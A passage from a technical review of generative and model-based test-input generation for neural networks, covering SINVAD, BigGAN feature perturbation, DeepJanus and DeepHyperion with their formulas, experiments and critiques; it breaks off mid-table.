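Zhao and colleagues had pursued nearly the same goal with a GAN in 2017, but they treated the changed prediction as a mistake. Kang and colleagues expected the image to be ambiguous to people too, and their published example could be a 4 or a 9. If the image is ambiguous, the changed prediction shows where the network separates the two classes and is not a failure. A developer can then judge whether that boundary is in a sensible place.

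Kang and colleagues checked the generated images with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons. Dropout normally runs only in training, but they left it on and measured how much the confidence scores varied, adding up the standard deviations for all classes. The total was 0.75 for 10,000 generated MNIST images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. On a second dataset the figures were 0.79 and 0.02. This dataset is listed as CIFAR-10 in the results but as SVHN in the description of the experiments.

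*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), a longer journal version, instead measured the gap between the network's two highest confidence scores. On MNIST, the gap averaged 0.06 for generated images and 0.996 for test images. On ImageNet-32, which contains ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 pixels square, the averages were 0.04 and 0.20. Both checks confirm that the generated images lie near the network's decision boundary, but they don't show that people would hesitate over how to classify them.

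### Disagreements and confusable classes

The same genetic algorithm can compare two networks, N and N′. Let c be the class that N′ gives the seed. The search rejects any image that N still puts in class c, and for the rest it multiplies the distance from the seed by

$$m=2+N(i)[c]-N'(i)[c],$$

where the brackets denote a network's confidence in class c. The multiplier is lowest when N′ is sure of the original class and N has abandoned it. DeepXplore also looked for disagreements, but only through a few permitted kinds of change.

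Kang and colleagues tried this on SVHN with their own nine-layer network and VGG-19, a standard classifier. They suggested that if many of the images had grey backgrounds, for example, a developer could infer that one of the networks handles such backgrounds badly. They published only a few examples and called the results "far from conclusive".

Another variant looks for images that the network puts in a chosen target class. This search often fails. Kang and colleagues call the share of attempts that succeed the class escape rate, and they use it to find pairs of classes that a network may confuse. To test this, they trained MNIST classifiers with increasing shares of the 0 and 1 labels mixed up. The escape rate between those digits rose well before the test error rate did.

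The 2024 version repeated this with three pairs of digits and three pairs of ImageNet-32 classes, such as spiders and Siamese cats. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the correlation between the amount of mixing and the escape rate was 0.88 on MNIST and 0.83 on ImageNet-32, compared with 0.53 and 0.45 for the test error. Once the mixing reached 20%, the two measures did about equally well.

This is the most practical of SINVAD's results because it doesn't require a correct label for every image. Some escapes happen because the image has actually turned into the target class, but these would also happen with a sound classifier, and the analysis subtracts that classifier's escape rate. However, a developer who suspects bad labels usually won't have a sound classifier for comparison.

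### What people saw in the images

The 2024 version also tested whether SINVAD's boundary images confuse people. For each of 100 seeds, Kang and colleagues made three images on the boundary between the same two classes, one with SINVAD and two with pixel attacks (FGSM and the attack of Carlini and Wagner). About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

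$$5-|\text{target rating}-\text{source rating}|.$$

An image rated 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9" gets a confusion score of 1, and an image rated 3 as both gets a score of 5. Of the four images compared for each seed, including the seed itself, SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the seeds from EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters.

Static could also score 5, since it looks equally unlike both classes, so Kang and colleagues added the two ratings. The sum averaged 6.12 for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real digits, while static rated 1 for each class would total 2. People evidently saw digits in SINVAD's images. They spent longer on them than on real digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1.

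The study supports the claim that moving through the latent space changes what people see, while pixel attacks mostly change only the network's output. This is only partly useful to a tester who wants true failures, because if people find an image equally like a 7 and a 9, neither answer from the network is clearly wrong.

### Choosing the VAE

A VAE also limits which images the search can reach. In the 2024 experiments, VAEs with small latent spaces reproduced typical digits well but not unusual ones. One odd-looking 7 was reconstructed as a 3, a 4 or a 9, depending on the VAE. Kang and colleagues recommend at least ten latent dimensions for simple datasets. Accuracy on the reconstructed images stopped improving well before the latent vector was as long as the image, and fell once the vector was longer than the image.

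Photographs require a much stronger generative model. A ten-class ImageNet-32 classifier was 67.4% accurate on the original test images, 59.5% after a very deep VAE had encoded and decoded them, and 32.6% after a simple VAE had done so. The simple VAE could therefore eliminate more than half of the correct answers before any search began. Kang and colleagues could not retrain the very deep VAE to try other designs because that can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also warn that a VAE rarely generates what is rare in its training data, such as faces from an under-represented group.

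### Changing features inside a GAN

A generator computes an image in layers, and its input is only one of the places where a search can intervene. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, changed the values inside BigGAN, a GAN that produces detailed ImageNet-style pictures of a requested class. If g<sub>i</sub> is layer i and a<sub>i</sub> its output, the altered generator computes

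$$a_i=g_i(a_{i-1})+p_i\odot\sigma_i .$$

The perturbation p<sub>i</sub> has one number for each neuron, and ⊙ multiplies each number by that neuron's usual spread σ<sub>i</sub>, so that a change of a given size has a similar effect on every neuron. Early layers mostly control coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and late layers control fine features, such as the texture of its bricks.

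The search generates an image, picks a wrong class at random and follows the gradient that moves the classifier's output towards that class. A limit on the total size of the perturbation starts at 1 and grows by 3% plus 0.1 after every step, until the classifier gives the chosen class. This usually takes about 100 steps and a minute of computing. The perturbation size needed is a measure of robustness, like the latent distance of Zhao and colleagues. Dunn and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. Larger numbers mean more robustness, but they are comparable only within a column.

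| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L<sub>2</sub> noise | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L<sub>∞</sub> noise | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes but roughly three times less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore fine texture depends more on coarse features, some of which are also unreliable. On MNIST, adversarial training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

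Five people judged the images. In each setting, they looked at about 192 unaltered images and rejected about 53 (28%) for not showing the requested class. The classifier had assigned every one of them to that class, so its agreement with the generator was not reliable evidence of a correct label. The results exclude the rejected images.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the method into a testing tool. The tool changes only the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers and has no human check. They defend the lack of a check with the earlier judgements, in which about 80% of the altered images kept the label of their seed, but those seeds had already passed the judges. If 28% of unscreened seeds have the wrong label, only about 58% of the tests start from a correctly labelled seed and keep that label after the change.

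### Finding a planted fault

Dunn and colleagues tested whether feature perturbation could show a developer what is wrong with a network, which a count of misclassified images does not. They trained eight classifiers with known faults. For one, they labelled pictures of castles and palaces "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, so a test that changed the classifier's output from "palace" to "castle" should make the sky cloudier. They made 200 tests for each classifier and counted by eye how often the altered picture revealed the fault.

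| Feature that decided between the classes | Share of tests that revealed it, in each direction |
|---|---|
| Colour saturation (alp or volcano) | 94% and 88% |
| Cloudy sky (palace or castle) | 67% and 73% |
| Leaves (orange or lemon) | 69% and 11% |
| Side of the handle (coffee mug or cup) | 15% and 16% |

BigGAN readily removed leaves from oranges but seldom added them to lemons, probably because it rarely generates lemons with leaves. Testing can therefore miss a fault when the generator cannot generate the images that would expose it. Dunn and colleagues do not report the same percentages for classifiers without the planted faults, so some of these changes might have appeared anyway.

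They also argue that feature perturbation and pixel attacks find different faults. When given tests made against EfficientNet, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s correctly classified 56% and 53% of those from pixel attacks, but only 27% and 24% of those from feature perturbation. These networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs is 57.9% and 55.5%, so the pixel attacks had almost no effect on them.

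The second pair is harder to interpret because the labels are doubtful. If only 58% of the feature tests are labelled correctly, a network that was as accurate on those as on photographs, and never gave the expected label on the others, would score about a third overall. The measured results are slightly below that.

### Who knew of whom

Dunn's group first wrote for machine learning researchers, in a 2019 paper on tuning a GAN to fool a classifier and a 2020 paper on feature perturbation. Their 2021 paper appeared at ISSTA, a software testing conference, and describes much the same method in terms of seeds, oracles and faults.

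| Paper | Cites Zhao and colleagues (2017) | Cites Song and colleagues (2018) | Cites DeepRoad | Cites SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | No | No | – | – |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2019 | No | Yes | No | – |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kang and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

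Song and colleagues' paper came out a few months after DeepRoad, so DeepRoad's developers could not have known it. Kang and colleagues did know it, and describe one of their searches as a similar setting with a different generative model and optimiser. Their search is closer to the one by Zhao and colleagues, whom they cite in neither version of their paper. By 2020 the testers knew some of the work on unrestricted adversarial examples, but they seem to have arrived at the nearest-image search independently.

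The two latent-space testing methods also developed separately. The 2021 feature-perturbation paper does not mention SINVAD, which was published a year earlier. Riccio and Tonella later had people judge images generated by both methods.

### Gradient search with a requested class

SINVAD's VAE cannot generate an image of a requested class. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) uses a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class label along with the latent vector. The paper cites Zhao and colleagues, SINVAD and the 2021 paper on feature perturbation, but not Song and colleagues, who had combined a requested class with gradient search seven years earlier.

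Their main system under test recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign in colour images 64 pixels square. For a class c, the program draws 16 latent numbers z between −1 and 1 and then repeats a PGD step 20 times:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-0.5,\,0.5]}\Big(\delta+0.05\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\delta,c)),c\big)\Big).$$

Here 𝓛 is the classifier's loss, and the clipping keeps every latent number within 0.5 of its starting value. Generating 86,000 images took about seven minutes. Speth and colleagues count a failure whenever the classifier does not predict the requested class. They compare the search with random sampling from the same VAE.

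| System under test | Failures, random sampling | Failures, gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |

The search finds about 10 to 75 times as many misbehaviours as chance does. Nobody judged the images, so it is unknown how many of these are true failures. This ratio is highest for the most accurate classifiers, for which a few badly drawn images can account for most of the disagreements.

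The same doubt applies to the results for individual signs. The classifier failed on 99.9% of the "bicycles crossing" images but only 2.6% of the "no entry" images. Speth and colleagues attribute the low figure to the sign's distinctive colour and shape, and note that the classifier tended to fail more often on signs with few training images. But the VAE learned from the same images, so it may also generate worse images of the rarer signs.

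They also planted a fault by mislabelling training images with bright surroundings. They then grouped the failing images by latent vector and measured how far the centre of each group was from the typical vector of a bright image. For the "no passing" sign, the centre of one group of 385 images from a faulty classifier was 0.41 away, while every group from the sound classifier was at least 1.09 away. The centre of the 385-image group decoded to a sign with bright surroundings. In this case, grouping the failures by latent vector pointed to a shared cause, which a list of misclassified images would not have done.

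Speth and colleagues had also planned to test object recognition on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Their conditional VAE produced only blurred images, so they did not test a classifier on them.

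## 2020: DeepJanus and the frontier of behaviours

A learned generator sometimes produces an input of the wrong class, and a tester cannot easily tell its mistakes from the classifier's. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) uses a hand-built model of the input instead. Its tool, DeepJanus, describes a handwritten digit by the curves that form it and a road by a few points along its centre line, then varies those curves and points much as SINVAD varies a latent vector.

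DeepJanus also has a different goal from SINVAD, whose boundary search returns a single image near the seed. DeepJanus collects pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't, and tries to make the pairs as different from each other as possible. The set of these pairs, which Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours, marks the edge of the region where the system behaves correctly.

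The idea comes from ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, which asks developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. If a system begins to fail only on inputs that make no sense, its frontier lies outside the valid inputs and it passes the check. Any valid input on the frontier points to a weakness.

Riccio and Tonella illustrate this with two handwritten 5s and two digit classifiers. The poor classifier misclassified images that hardly differed from the originals and were still obvious 5s. The good one misclassified an image whose upper part had closed into a circle and could pass for a 9, and another that resembled no digit at all.

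### Digits and roads as control points

To model a digit, DeepJanus runs Potrace, a program that converts a grid of pixels into smooth curves in the SVG image format. Each piece of the result is a Bézier curve with a start point P<sub>0</sub>, an end point P<sub>1</sub> and two control points C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>:

$$B(t)=(1-t)^3P_0+3(1-t)^2t\,C_1+3(1-t)t^2C_2+t^3P_1 .$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve leaves P<sub>0</sub> in the direction of C<sub>1</sub> and reaches P<sub>1</sub> from the direction of C<sub>2</sub>. Moving one control point bends a whole stretch of the curve but keeps it smooth, so a small move looks like a change in handwriting. A graphics library then turns the curves back into a 28×28-pixel image for the classifier.

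The second system under test is a car in BeamNG, a driving simulator with realistic physics. A neural network with NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design computes the steering angle from the camera image, and the car must stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road. DeepJanus models the road's centre line as a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through a list of control points. A seed road has ten control points, spaced 25 metres apart. Roads must fit inside a fixed-size square and may not cross themselves. The weather is always clear, and grass surrounds the road.

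These two tasks need different oracles. A generated digit keeps the label of its seed, so a large enough change can make that label wrong. The car should stay in its lane whatever the shape of the road, so the expected behaviour stays the same, and the only doubt is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to drive that road.

### Scoring a pair

Each candidate x in the search is a pair of inputs, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>. DeepJanus scores it with two fitness functions. One measures how close the pair is to the frontier:

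$$f_2(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{eval}(m_1)\cdot\mathrm{eval}(m_2) & \text{if this product is positive}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the search tries to make it small. For a digit, eval is the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

Suppose both members of a pair should be 5s. The classifier gives the first a confidence of 0.52 for "5" and 0.41 for the nearest rival, a margin of +0.11. It gives the second 0.44 for "5" and 0.49 for "6", a margin of −0.05. The product of the margins is negative (−0.0055), so f<sub>2</sub> is −1 and the pair is on the frontier. If the second margin were +0.05, both answers would be right and f<sub>2</sub> would be 0.0055. The product is also positive when both answers are wrong, so the search can approach the frontier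 from either side.

For a road, eval is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the lane width and d is the distance from the car's centre of mass to the middle of the lane. The value becomes negative when the centre of mass leaves the lane, so a car can have two wheels over the line without failing.

The other fitness function, which the search tries to make large, rewards pairs that are unlike those already found and whose members are alike:

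$$f_1(x)=\mathrm{spars}(x,A)-k\,\mathrm{dist}(m_1,m_2).$$

Here A is the archive of frontier pairs found so far, and spars(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest pair in it. For digits, dist is the L<sub>2</sub> distance between the pixels. For roads, it is a weighted Levenshtein distance, which adds up the edits needed to turn one road's sequence of points and angles into the other's.

The constant k was 0.1 for digits, which gives novelty far more weight than similarity within the pair. A pair that lies 6 from the archive with members 2 apart scores 5.8, while one that lies 5 from the archive with members 1 apart scores 4.9. Rewarding candidates for being different, as well as good, is called novelty search. Riccio and Tonella added it because their early trials got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

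### The search step by step

The two goals can conflict, so DeepJanus keeps them separate instead of adding them into one score. It builds on NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both functions and better on at least one. NSGA-II puts the pairs that no other pair dominates in the first rank, those that only first-rank pairs dominate in the second, and so on. Within a rank, it gives priority to pairs in less crowded regions.

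1. Take seeds that the system handles correctly. Copy each seed twice and mutate one copy to make a pair.
2. Run the system on both members of every pair, compute the two fitness values and put any frontier pairs forward for the archive.
3. Choose parents by tournament, comparing two pairs at a time and keeping the better.
4. In each offspring, pick one member and move one of its points by a random amount. Try again if the result breaks a rule of the model or is identical to its parent or partner.
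5. Repopulate: replace a few of the most dominated pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that have not yet produced a frontier pair.
6. Evaluate parents and offspring together, update the archive, keep the best pairs and return to step 3.

A new frontier pair enters the archive if its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds a threshold t<sub>a</sub>. Otherwise, the archive keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar members. A low threshold gives a large, detailed archive, and a high one gives a few widely spaced pairs.

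| Setting | Digits | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the population | 100 | 12 |
| Generations | 4,000 | 100 |
| Size of a mutation | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Archive threshold t<sub>a</sub> | 4 | 35 |
| Constant k | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The method needs the classifier's confidence scores or the car's position, but no gradients, so it works with black-box access.

### A good and a poor version of each system

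Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each system to test whether the frontier could be used to distinguish them. The good digit classifier had a test accuracy of 99.11%. The poor one, which had the same design and data but a learning rate a thousand times lower, reached 84.34%. The good driving model's training data included 30 varied roads, while the poor one was trained on a single road shaped like a sine wave.

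For each classifier they selected 90 misclassified frontier images, nine per digit, and asked crowd workers which digit each showed. One person judged each image, and it counted as valid if the answer matched the seed's digit. For roads they used the guidelines of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres) at the car's speed of 15 miles an hour. A road with a tighter curve counted as invalid.

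| System | Frontier inputs checked | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 90 | 69 | 76.7% |
| Poor classifier | 90 | 82 | 91.1% |
| Good driver | 142 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Poor driver | 229 | 56 | 24.5% |

Both differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction. The road results also fit the stronger claim that a good system fails only where inputs stop being valid. The good driver's one valid road exceeded the minimum radius by less than five inches.

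The digit results do not fit that claim. People saw the intended digit in more than three-quarters of the good classifier's frontier images, so most of those images were true failures. Riccio and Tonella reply that the images were hard for people as well. People who recognised the digit rated their confidence on a scale from −2 (not at all confident) to +2 (very confident), averaging 0.46 for the good classifier's images and 1.52 for the poor one's. This supports the weaker claim that a good classifier tends to fail on images that people also find difficult.

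The digit survey measured label preservation more than validity, since a 5 that had become a clear 6 counted as invalid. Judges also had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9, so someone looking at a meaningless shape could still guess the expected digit. Each image had only one judge, so there was no other answer to compare the guess with.

The road guideline is also an imperfect test of validity, because it is meant for designing highways, and a competent driver might well manage a curve slightly tighter than it recommends. The invalid frontier roads had an average minimum radius of 37 feet for the good driver and 40 feet for the poor one. A self-driving car may be expected to handle some of these roads.

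### The frontier radius

A developer may want a single number to compare two systems without asking people about every input. Riccio and Tonella propose the frontier radius, the average distance of the frontier inputs in a set S from a simple reference input Ω:

$$\mathrm{radius}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\mathrm{dist}(m,\Omega).$$

The reference for the driver is a straight road. The reference for the classifier is a digit from Freestyle Script, a computer font that looks handwritten. The inner radius uses the members the system handled correctly, and the outer radius uses those it got wrong. A larger radius should mean the system tolerates larger departures from an easy input.

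They ran DeepJanus ten times on each version, using only 5s for the classifiers, and ran DLFuzz on the classifiers from the same seeds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions had the same average radius.

| Tool and measure | Good version | Poor version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, digits, inner radius | 10.58 | 10.28 | 0.0003 |
| DeepJanus, digits, outer radius | 10.60 | 10.33 | 0.0006 |
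| DeepJanus, roads, inner radius | 55.97 | 52.85 | 0.018 |
| DeepJanus, roads, outer radius | 57.24 | 55.57 | 0.093 |
| DLFuzz, digits, outer radius | 9.89 | 9.98 | 0.385 |

The radius differs reliably between the two classifiers, but by less than 3%, even though their accuracies differ by almost 15 points. For the drivers, only the difference in inner radius is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Riccio and Tonella nevertheless describe the radius as significantly larger for both good systems.

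DLFuzz did not separate the classifiers, and the small difference it found was in the wrong direction. This is unsurprising, since DLFuzz stops soon after leaving the seed and does not try to spread its images out. It could not test the drivers, because it alters one camera image at a time and cannot show whether a wrong steering angle would take the car off the road.

Riccio and Tonella also conclude from DeepJanus's larger radii that it explores more of the frontier than DLFuzz. The distance measure may explain part of the difference in radii. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) notes that redrawing a digit from curves leaves its pixels either black or white, which skews one of the measures in its own comparison. The sharper contrast could also increase the pixel distance from the reference digit, even where the shape is no more unusual. The comparison between the good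 and the poor classifier avoids this problem because DeepJanus redrew the images for both.

Human judgements distinguished the good version from the poor one more clearly than the radius did. Riccio and Tonella paired frontier inputs from the two versions and asked two crowd workers per pair which digit was easier to recognise or which road was easier to drive. Both workers chose the poor version's input as easier for 77% of the digit pairs and 79% of the road pairs, and the good version's for only 4% and 9%. They disagreed on the rest. Looking at a sample of the frontier therefore seems a better way to compare two systems than calculating its average distance from a reference.

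### Limits of the method

DeepJanus requires a model of the input, and for many kinds of input nobody has one. Curves can represent pen strokes well, but not photographs of everyday scenes. In their 2022 comparison of test generators, Riccio and Tonella reused the digit model for SVHN's house numbers, with poor results. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet experiments because they had no effective model for such photographs. According to *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the effectiveness of model-based tools still depends on how faithful the model is.

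Even a faithful model covers only some of the ways inputs vary. DeepJanus moves the points of an existing digit but never adds a stroke. The road model has no rain, darkness or other cars. A driver that fails in rain could still pass the check, because its frontier could be made up entirely of invalid roads.

The distance measure affects which pairs enter the archive, how diverse they appear and how large the radius is. Pixel distance exaggerates small shifts in position, so an archive may look more varied than it is. Riccio and Tonella tried other reference inputs and reached the same conclusions, but they did not report tests with other distance measures. Like latent distance, the radius rewards a system for keeping its answer even when the input no longer makes sense.

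Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on two tasks, and for each they compared a good model with one they had deliberately trained badly. Developers more often need to choose between two models that both work well.

### Later uses and extensions

Later researchers have mostly reused or adapted parts of DeepJanus instead of repeating the original experiment. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) used DeepJanus's road model to test the simulator's built-in driving agent. They searched for roads that push the car as far as possible from the lane's centre, without trying to stay near the frontier.

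*DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to a system that estimates where a person is looking from a picture of an eye. The input model is the settings of UnityEyes, a program that renders eyes, and includes head angle, pupil size and lighting. UnityEyes supplies the true gaze angle with every picture, so the test does not rely on a seed's label.

They tested whether generated inputs help a test set detect faults. They planted faults in the training process, for example by removing or mislabelling data, and trained 20 copies of the faulty network and 20 of the sound one. A test set detects the fault if the two groups score measurably differently on it. They added each tool's inputs to test sets that they had deliberately weakened. For DeepJanus, they added the inputs that the sound network still classified correctly.

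| Test set | Digits: inputs added | Digits: detection score | Gaze: inputs added | Gaze: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened test set | 0 | 2% | 0 | 29% |
| With DeepJanus inputs | 8 | 61% | 76 | 33% |
| With DLFuzz inputs | 91 | 85% | – | – |
| With DeepMetis inputs | 19 | 89% | 517 | 68% |

Eight digits from just inside the frontier raised the score by 59 points, which suggests that such inputs are good at exposing a change in the network. DLFuzz and DeepMetis scored higher, but they had access to the faulty networks while DeepJanus used only the sound one, so the scores are not directly comparable. On the gaze task, however, DeepJanus's inputs hardly helped.

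The closest later test of the frontier idea is *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), which keeps the track fixed and varies the car's starting position, direction and speed. Its tool, GenBo, looks for two nearly identical starting states, one from which the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds and one from which it does not. GenBo makes the start harder in small steps until the car fails, then uses binary search to find the step at which the car begins to fail. Explicit rules define a valid start as one in which the car is inside the lane, travels at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and points within 20 degrees of the road's direction.

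They compared five drivers: four DAVE-2 networks from different stages of training and an autopilot that knows the exact layout of the track. All four networks could drive the track under normal conditions. The radius here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the starting states that lead to failure are from a stationary car in the middle of the lane. They also added a measure called recoverability, which is how often a driver stays in the lane when it starts from the other drivers' boundary states.

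| Driver | Boundary pairs per run | Radius | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, least trained | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Network 2 | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
| Network 3 | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Network 4, most trained | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

The radius distinguished only the weakest network from the rest. The autopilot had the same radius as network 3, although it recovered far more often. This matches the doubt about the original experiment that a radius can reveal a bad system but may not rank good ones. Recoverability distinguishes the drivers better because it tests each one on the others' hard cases.

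Biagiola and Tonella also found that boundary pairs are unstable. The simulator's timing varies slightly between runs, and a car that starts at the edge of failure may recover in one run and crash in the next. They therefore ran each candidate pair three times during the search and ten more times afterwards. DeepJanus's road pairs could have the same problem, since their two members are also nearly identical.

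The boundary states were useful for training. Biagiola and Tonella had the autopilot drive from the failing starts, added its steering to the training data and retrained the two best networks. On eight other tracks, the average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for network 3 and from 18.8% to 32.5% for network 4. Both still failed every time, or almost every time, on several tracks.

DeepJanus mutates inputs at random. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an explanation method to estimate which parts of an input most influence the prediction, and then changes the control points or words near those parts. It found up to 125% more failures on digits, 208% more on film reviews and 27% more on roads than DeepJanus, within half the iterations. People judged about 90% of the failure-inducing inputs valid, but only about 70% kept their expected label.

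## 2021 to 2024: DeepHyperion and maps of failures by input feature

DeepJanus returns a collection of inputs close to the point of failure, but developers have to look through them to find what they have in common. DeepHyperion, a later tool from the same research group, sorts the inputs as it finds them (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, *DEEPHYPERION*, 2021). It uses a grid whose axes are features that people can recognise, such as how bold a digit's strokes are and how often they break off. The search tries to fill each cell with the input that the system handles worst. The finished grid, or feature map, shows which kinds of input the system handles poorly.

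### The worst-handled input in each cell

The underlying algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it using robot design as an example. MAP-Elites searches for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight, rather than only the fastest overall. Mouret and Clune call this illumination, because it shows what is achievable in each part of the feature space. Nobody knows in advance which blueprint will give a robot of a certain height and weight, so the program has to alter a blueprint, simulate the resulting robot and measure both.

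DeepHyperion looks for the worst-handled input instead of the fastest robot. It uses DeepJanus's models of digits and roads, and almost the same scores. The fitness of a digit is the classifier's margin, meaning its confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other. The fitness of a road is the smallest distance between the car's centre and the edge of its lane. Both are negative when the system fails, and the search tries to make the fitness as low as possible. On digits it runs as follows:

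1. Take 900 test images of the digit 5, convert them to curves and keep 800 that are well spread over the map.
2. Put each digit in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the one with the lowest fitness.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its digit and shift the copy's control points slightly, as DeepJanus does.
4. Measure the new digit's features and fitness. Store it if its cell is empty or if its fitness is lower than that of the digit already there.
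5. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

Suppose a cell holds a digit with a margin of +0.30. A new digit with a margin of +0.05 would replace it, even though the classifier gets both right. A digit with a margin of −0.20 would then replace the second one.

In step 3, an easy digit is as likely to become a parent as a hard one, whereas most evolutionary algorithms breed mainly from the best candidates. This keeps the search from concentrating on one kind of failure. Mouret and Clune add that the best occupant of a cell may descend from an occupant of a very different cell, so searching all the cells together can work better than searching each one separately.

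During the search, feature i of an input gives its coordinate on the map as

$$x_i=\lfloor\alpha_i f_i\rfloor ,$$

where f<sub>i</sub> is the measured value, α<sub>i</sub> is a constant that sets the width of the cells, and the brackets mean rounding down. The map grows whenever an input falls outside its current range. To compare maps from different runs, Zohdinasab and colleagues rescale them to a common number of cells, GS:

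$$x_i'=\left\lfloor GS\,\frac{f_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}\right\rfloor .$$

If the number of light pixels ranges from 40 to 240 across all the maps and there are 25 cells, a digit with 120 light pixels goes in cell ⌊25 × 80/200⌋ = 10, counting from 0.

An empty cell is ambiguous. There may be no input with that combination of features, or the search may have failed to find one.

### Choosing and measuring the features

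DeepHyperion's four developers chose the features by looking at examples. Three of them began with 30 MNIST images, two people to each image, and made up labels for whatever seemed to distinguish the images. They rated each feature on a five-point scale and discussed ratings more than one point apart. They then rated another 600 images, 200 each. All four did the same with 440 randomly generated roads.

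People cannot rate every new digit generated during a search, so each feature also needed a formula. The team tried several formulas per feature and kept the one whose values correlated best with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Feature | Formula | Raters within one point | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: boldness | Number of pixels brighter than 127 out of 255 | 100% | 0.67 |
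| Digit: discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit: rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the non-black pixels | Added after the pilot | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road: smoothness | Radius of the tightest curve | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Road: complexity | Number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
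| Road: orientation | Number of 10-degree sectors that the road's directions cover | 89.5% | 0.66 |

The raters often disagreed about how smooth a digit was, and no formula matched their ratings, so Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the feature. A classifier might well have trouble with angular digits, but no map would show it. The rotation formula had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ratings, which accounts for less than a fifth of their variation, so digits in the same column of the map may not look equally tilted to a person.

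For the driving system, DeepHyperion added two features of the car's behaviour, taken from earlier work on driving quality. They are how much the steering angle varies and the car's average position in its lane, and both are known only after the simulated drive.

### Comparison with DeepJanus and DLFuzz

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion, DeepJanus and DLFuzz 30 times each on the digit classifier, for an hour per run. They ran the first two 10 times each on the driving system, for ten hours per run. They placed every tool's inputs on maps with up to 25 cells per feature and counted the mapped misbehaviours, which are the cells containing at least one failure. They also measured how far apart those cells were. If F is the set of failing cells, its sparseness is

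$$\frac1{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\max_{j\in F}\mathrm{dist}(i,j),$$

the average distance from a failing cell to the farthest other one, counted in steps along the axes.

On digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. When the features were rotation and boldness, it beat the next best tool by more than 250 cells. Its failures were significantly sparser in every case. On roads, the largest difference was on the map of the two behavioural features, where DeepHyperion found failures in 53.4 cells on average, 48.3 more than DeepJanus. Its failures were sparser on four of the five road maps.

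The total number of misbehaviours per run differed even more:

| System | Tool | Average misbehaviours per run |
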